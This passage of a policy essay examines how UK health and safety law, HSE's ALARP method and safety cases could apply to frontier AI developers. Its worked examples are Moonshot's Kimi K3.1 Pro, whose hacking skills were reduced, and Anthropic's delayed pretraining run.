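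A different duty, in section 6, requires those who design, manufacture, import or supply articles for use at work to make them safe. The government has confirmed, in an answer carried by Parallel Parliament, that this duty covers AI and machine learning software, and it leaves suppliers to develop their own tests. But section 6 is about dangers that arise while someone at work is using the article. It could cover an AI system that gave a chemical plant operator a dangerous instruction, but not a terrorist using a chatbot at home.

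Most frontier developers are American or Chinese, and the Act generally applies only in Great Britain and, by special order, offshore. Some developers have British offices, but a foreign company may make all its decisions about training and release abroad. Section 6 partly fills this gap by placing duties on importers. A British employer that downloads a Chinese model is also responsible for how it uses the model at work, but neither rule gives an inspector much power over a developer in China.

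HSE might not be the enforcing authority even for a developer in London. HSE explains that local authorities generally enforce health and safety law in offices, where AI researchers mostly work. In principle, borough council inspectors could therefore have to ask a company why it had not removed virology papers from its training data.

HSE would also lack its strongest power, which is to withhold the consent that some high-risk activities need, because nobody needs a licence from HSE to train or release a frontier model. An inspector would have to rely on the general duties, and would usually start with only a letter. Ministers could create a permissioning regime through new regulations, as they did for carbon dioxide pipelines, but those regulations came almost 15 years after HSE's first technical conclusion.

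### HSE's stated role in AI

HSE says it regulates AI that affects health and safety in the workplaces where it enforces the law, AI used to design, make and supply workplace machinery and products, and AI that affects "HSE's role to protect people and places". The third category seems broad enough to include a frontier model, but the examples in the September 2025 version of HSE's description are building safety, chemicals and pesticides, all of which it already regulates. Neither version of the description mentions frontier developers.

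HSE Network's *A look at the HSE’s regulatory approach to Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026) describes a January 2026 statement that places AI within existing health and safety law. HSE wants AI risk to become "no longer novel", so that employers manage it like any other risk. An employer whose use of AI affects health and safety must assess the risks, including cyber threats, and reduce them so far as is reasonably practicable.

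For 2026/27, HSE plans new guidance on how the law applies to AI, and research into how relying on AI affects people's thinking in major hazard industries. AISI has supported HSE's work on AI in process safety. All of this concerns the use of AI at sites such as chemical works, not what the developer should have done before releasing the model.

### Proposals to borrow the method

Several researchers have proposed adopting safety cases for frontier AI without HSE's legal regime. Anthropic and Google DeepMind mention safety cases in their safety frameworks, and AISI made them a research topic in 2024. Two influential papers, by Clymer and colleagues and by Buhl and colleagues, justified the idea partly by pointing to industries that already use safety cases.

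In *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, Feakins, Habli and Morgan object that most of this work uses the term "safety case" but leaves out much of the method. A typical AI safety case is an argument that a finished model is safe to deploy because tests have found nothing seriously wrong. Aircraft engineers also test their designs, but they base their claim of safety on decisions made throughout development. Feakins and colleagues therefore want developers to start the case before training and maintain it until they retire the model. It would cover choices such as whether to change the training data to limit the model's knowledge of weapons, or adopt a design whose reasoning is harder to follow.

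They also criticise a template for supporting the claim that a system "poses no risk of novel Cyberattack" with evidence but no argument. Rushton and Finch found the same weakness in chemical companies' safety reports.

Greenblatt, a critic of safety cases, thinks they have bad "epistemic effects" (they distort how people reason) and that developers should concentrate on collecting evidence. Feakins and colleagues reply that a proper safety case collects evidence about risk throughout development. HSE's experience supports both sides. Its list of pitfalls includes assessments that operators wrote to justify decisions they had already made, but inspectors could find such faults because operators had to write down their reasoning.

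Westover (2026), in *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now*, raises a broader objection to a scheme in which a company can deploy a model only if outside auditors find its safety case convincing, and must otherwise halt development. He thinks this would act too late, because companies would slow down only when they were already close to danger. It would also do nothing about research that someone might steal before the company had built a dangerous model. A safety case that began before training would partly answer this objection, since it would cover security and could stop a training run, but it would not slow down research in general.

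Westover's other main objection is harder to answer. He argues that nobody yet knows, even in theory, how to make a compelling case that a dangerously capable model is safe, so auditors would have to rely on unprincipled judgements, and commercial pressure would probably push them towards approval. On paper, R2P2 places an activity in the unacceptable region if nobody can find a control that HSE is confident would work. But a regulator has to be willing to call an activity unacceptable. The COMAH inspectors who rejected operators' assessments had specialist staff and long experience of similar equipment. An AI regulator would start with much less experience.

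Westover prefers simple limits, such as barring companies from using models less than six months old for AI research. An inspector could check such a rule without judging a safety case, but the rule would treat careful and careless developers alike.

Amodei supports something closer to permissioning. He wants legislation to require outside testing, and a risk assessment whenever a company starts training a new frontier model or deploying it internally. The government could block a model that posed an "unacceptable risk to the public" (quoted in Lifland, 2026, *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*). Lifland agrees that the government should have this power, but expects the judgement calls to be contested. The "unacceptable risk" test resembles the upper limit in HSE's tolerability framework. HSE would also expect the developer to keep reducing the risk once it was below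 that limit.

### The five steps applied to Kimi K3.1 Pro

In October 2026, the Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K3.1 Pro and promised to publish its weights by 4 November. Further training had made the model better at exploiting software flaws. According to *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026), Moonshot traced the improvement to security material in the general training data and to a set of security tasks used in reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for succeeding. Moonshot removed both and kept the general coding tasks.

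It then tested the model on recently disclosed flaws in programs such as the Linux kernel. The model received the source code and a short hint, and had to make the target program run code of its choice within three attempts. Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, gives the results:

| Model | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3, the predecessor | 33.3% |
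| K3.1 Pro without the removal | 90.5% |
| K3.1 Pro as released | 81% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash, a rival open model | 85.7% |

The removal doubled the model's failures, from 9.5% to 19%, but it reversed only about a sixth of the improvement since K3.

HSE has no authority over Moonshot's decision, but a developer could still reason through its five steps. The first is to review the possible accidents, such as an attacker using the downloaded model to disable a hospital's computers. The second and third are to identify good practice and follow it, but little exists. The EU code includes filtering training data among its measures but does not specify how much a developer must remove. The fourth is to ask what else would work. Moonshot could have removed more training data, given defenders access first, delayed releasing the weights, or kept the model on its own servers.

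The fifth step is to decide which of these measures are reasonably practicable. Moonshot could estimate much of the cost of removing the data, including staff time and the computing needed to train and test a version for comparison. It could also measure the lost capability. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* reports that the model scored 65.7% on a demanding coding test, less than a point behind Claude Opus 5.5, so it evidently still codes well after the removal. Comparing that score with the score of a version trained without the removal would measure the loss better.

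The benefit is much harder to estimate, because a test score doesn't measure the number of attacks. Suppose an attacker has found five flaws in a company's systems, and the model's chance of exploiting each one equals its test score, independently of the others. If any one flaw is enough to get in, the removal barely lowers the attacker's chance of success, from 99.999% to 99.975%. If the attacker has to exploit all five in sequence, the chance falls from 61% to 35%.

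If the removal cost £5m and preventing a death is worth £2.5m, the proportion factor depends on the kind of attack and on how many people such attacks would otherwise kill. All the inputs in this table except the test scores are invented, and deaths are assumed to fall in proportion to successful attacks.

| Expected deaths without the removal | Any one of five flaws is enough | The attack needs one particular flaw | The attack needs all five flaws |
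|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8,300 | 19 | 4.7 |
| 100 | 83 | 0.19 | 0.05 |

The factor ranges from 0.05 to 8,300. The removal would be compulsory at the low end and absurd at the high end. In the earlier shut-off system example, a hundredfold uncertainty about frequency was enough to change the answer. Here the range is more than 100,000-fold, and nobody has evidence that would rule out most of it.

Two other effects could reduce the estimated benefit. An attacker who could not use the stronger version of Kimi might use DeepSeek's model instead, and would then lose only 4.8 percentage points, not 9.5. The removal might also hinder defenders. Moonshot argues that open models help organisations secure their own software, including old systems that receive little attention (Baptista, 2026, *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model as fears grow*). If a weaker model leaves more flaws unrepaired,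 that harm reduces the benefit and could conceivably outweigh it.

### What precaution would require

HSE can reach a decision without a stable proportion factor by applying its precautionary approach. In the withdrawn HID circular, HSE expected duty holders to adopt any measure that was reasonable at first sight. Moonshot's data removal would probably qualify, because it has a measured effect, acts on the model itself rather than on users' behaviour, and was evidently affordable for Moonshot.

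An inspector would then ask why Moonshot had stopped there, since a duty holder must adopt every reasonably practicable option. Keeping the weights private would give much more protection, because Moonshot could monitor users and improve its safeguards later. But Moonshot would have to give up the open release, which is a large sacrifice for a company whose product is an open model. Delaying the release would be a smaller sacrifice, and would give defenders time to use the model to find and repair flaws before attackers had it.

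Moonshot says it aims not to release open weights that "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability", and that K3.1 Pro is weaker than closed models that have been public for at least three months. HSE would regard this as relevant but insufficient. If attackers can already do the same damage with another model, withholding Kimi prevents less harm, which matters under the ALARP test. But attackers can't download a closed model and remove its safeguards, so DeepSeek's open model is the fairer comparison. DeepSeek could make the same argument about Kimi, and then each company would be using the other's release to justify its own.

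### Anthropic's delayed training run

Moonshot changed a model it was about to release, while Anthropic delayed one it had not yet trained. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) reproduces a passage in which Amodei wrote that the company had postponed pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, by at least six weeks, from November to January. Anthropic wanted time to improve the security of its model weights and the alignment of its models, meaning how reliably they behave as their developers intend. No incident had prompted the delay.

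Under HSE's rule on higher standards adopted by a few employers, this would not oblige OpenAI or Google to wait six weeks, and Anthropic could return to a lower standard later, provided its risks were still ALARP.

HSE also could not easily recognise the delay as good practice in its present form, because a recognised standard must be specific enough for others to follow and Amodei wrote only of "a higher standard of alignment and security". Waiting six weeks makes a model safer only if the company uses the time to improve something. A regulator would therefore want to know what level of security Anthropic had reached by January, and could then ask competitors to reach the same level, with or without a delay.

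Competitors would still have to consider the idea, because at the fourth step a developer should list any measure that might work. An inspector with authority over OpenAI could reasonably ask whether its security was good enough for its next training run, and why it had not delayed the run to improve that security.

Lifland, of the forecasting group AI Futures Project, gives a median estimate that the delay will postpone dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, because Anthropic's other research continues, though he thinks this is slightly too low. But the estimate covers only the time gained, and Amodei's main reasons for the delay were security and alignment. Anthropic is also experimenting with a 14-day wait before it uses each new model for capabilities research. Lifland expects this to have a larger effect if the company keeps doing it, delaying the full automation of AI research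 by about two weeks.

Amodei calls six weeks "very substantial" in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. HSE would count time and lost production as part of the sacrifice. But much of this sacrifice arises because competitors do not have to wait. If the law required the same security from all of them, each would fall less far behind its competitors by complying, so a measure that looks disproportionate for one company could be reasonably practicable for the whole industry. This would not help against foreign competitors that the law could not reach.

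Amodei hopes for a "Race to the Top", in which competition for staff and customers leads other companies to copy Anthropic's good practices. After Buncefield, the best depots' overfill protection also became the norm, but only once regulators had written it into a standard and given every operator a deadline.

### How AI differs from industrial plant

HSE's figures for individual risk apply to someone in a fixed relation to the hazard, such as a child in the nearest house, but nobody has a comparable relation to an AI model. The developer, the servers, the attacker and the victims may be in four different countries, and no local authority could write an emergency plan for the surrounding area.

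It is also unclear what counts as a single activity. If 20 models each had a 1 in 5,000 chance a year of causing an accident that killed 50 people, each would just meet R2P2's criterion, but together they would cause such an accident about once every 250 years. Pipeline operators have similar difficulty choosing what length of pipe to assess, and the draft spaceflight guidance covers rockets that leave their launch site. The lack of a fixed site therefore makes HSE's method harder to apply, but not impossible. A regulator would have to set new criteria, however, because HSE based its own on industrial installations.

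The speed of change is a more serious problem. In July 2026, the British and American government testers UK AISI and CAISI found that Kimi K3 performed well below the latest frontier models at cyber tasks (*UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities*, 2026). About 14 weeks after K3's release, Moonshot launched a successor that solved more than twice as many tasks on its exploit test. COMAH assessments once lasted more than a year, and at that speed a regulator would still have been assessing K3 when its successor appeared. A regulator could require a new assessment whenever a model's capabilities rose by a set amount, but it would need enough staff to finish each one before the next model was ready.

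Nobody can recall an open-weight model once people have copied it. HSE therefore could not rely on its power to stop an activity, as it can with a dangerous refinery, or on the operator's continuing duty to improve its controls. Nearly all the precautions have to be in place before publication. HSE's method can take account of this, because it already calls for more caution when harm is irreversible. The likely result is a much stricter test for open models than for closed ones, even for developers whose open models do a great deal of good.

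Amodei expects AI to bring great benefits in medicine, science and the reduction of poverty. HSE's method allows for such benefits when society decides whether to tolerate an activity, but a duty holder deciding whether to adopt a particular safeguard weighs only the risk against the money, time and trouble the safeguard would take. A developer could not refuse to filter its training data because its model might one day help to cure cancer. *Is Your Model Risk ALARP?* proposes a more permissive approach for engineering models, in which the duty holder also counts downstream benefits when comparing alternatives. That is reasonable when a model helps an engineer find cracks in a bridge, because the people who cross the bridge both benefit from the model and bear its risk. It is harder to justify when the benefits are speculative and the developer profits from estimating them generously.

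Closing a British refinery makes its neighbours safer even if a foreign company builds another abroad, but if a careful AI developer stops, a less careful competitor may build a similar model that endangers the same people. Amodei gives this as one reason not to stop, arguing that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first. The HID circular required a duty holder to count risk transferred to other people only as far as it controlled that risk, so a developer could not have used a rival's likely behaviour to excuse missing safeguards. That rule is sensible for filters and security, which do little to help a rival, but it works less well for a decision to stop or delay development, because the rival's response may determine whether the public is any safer.
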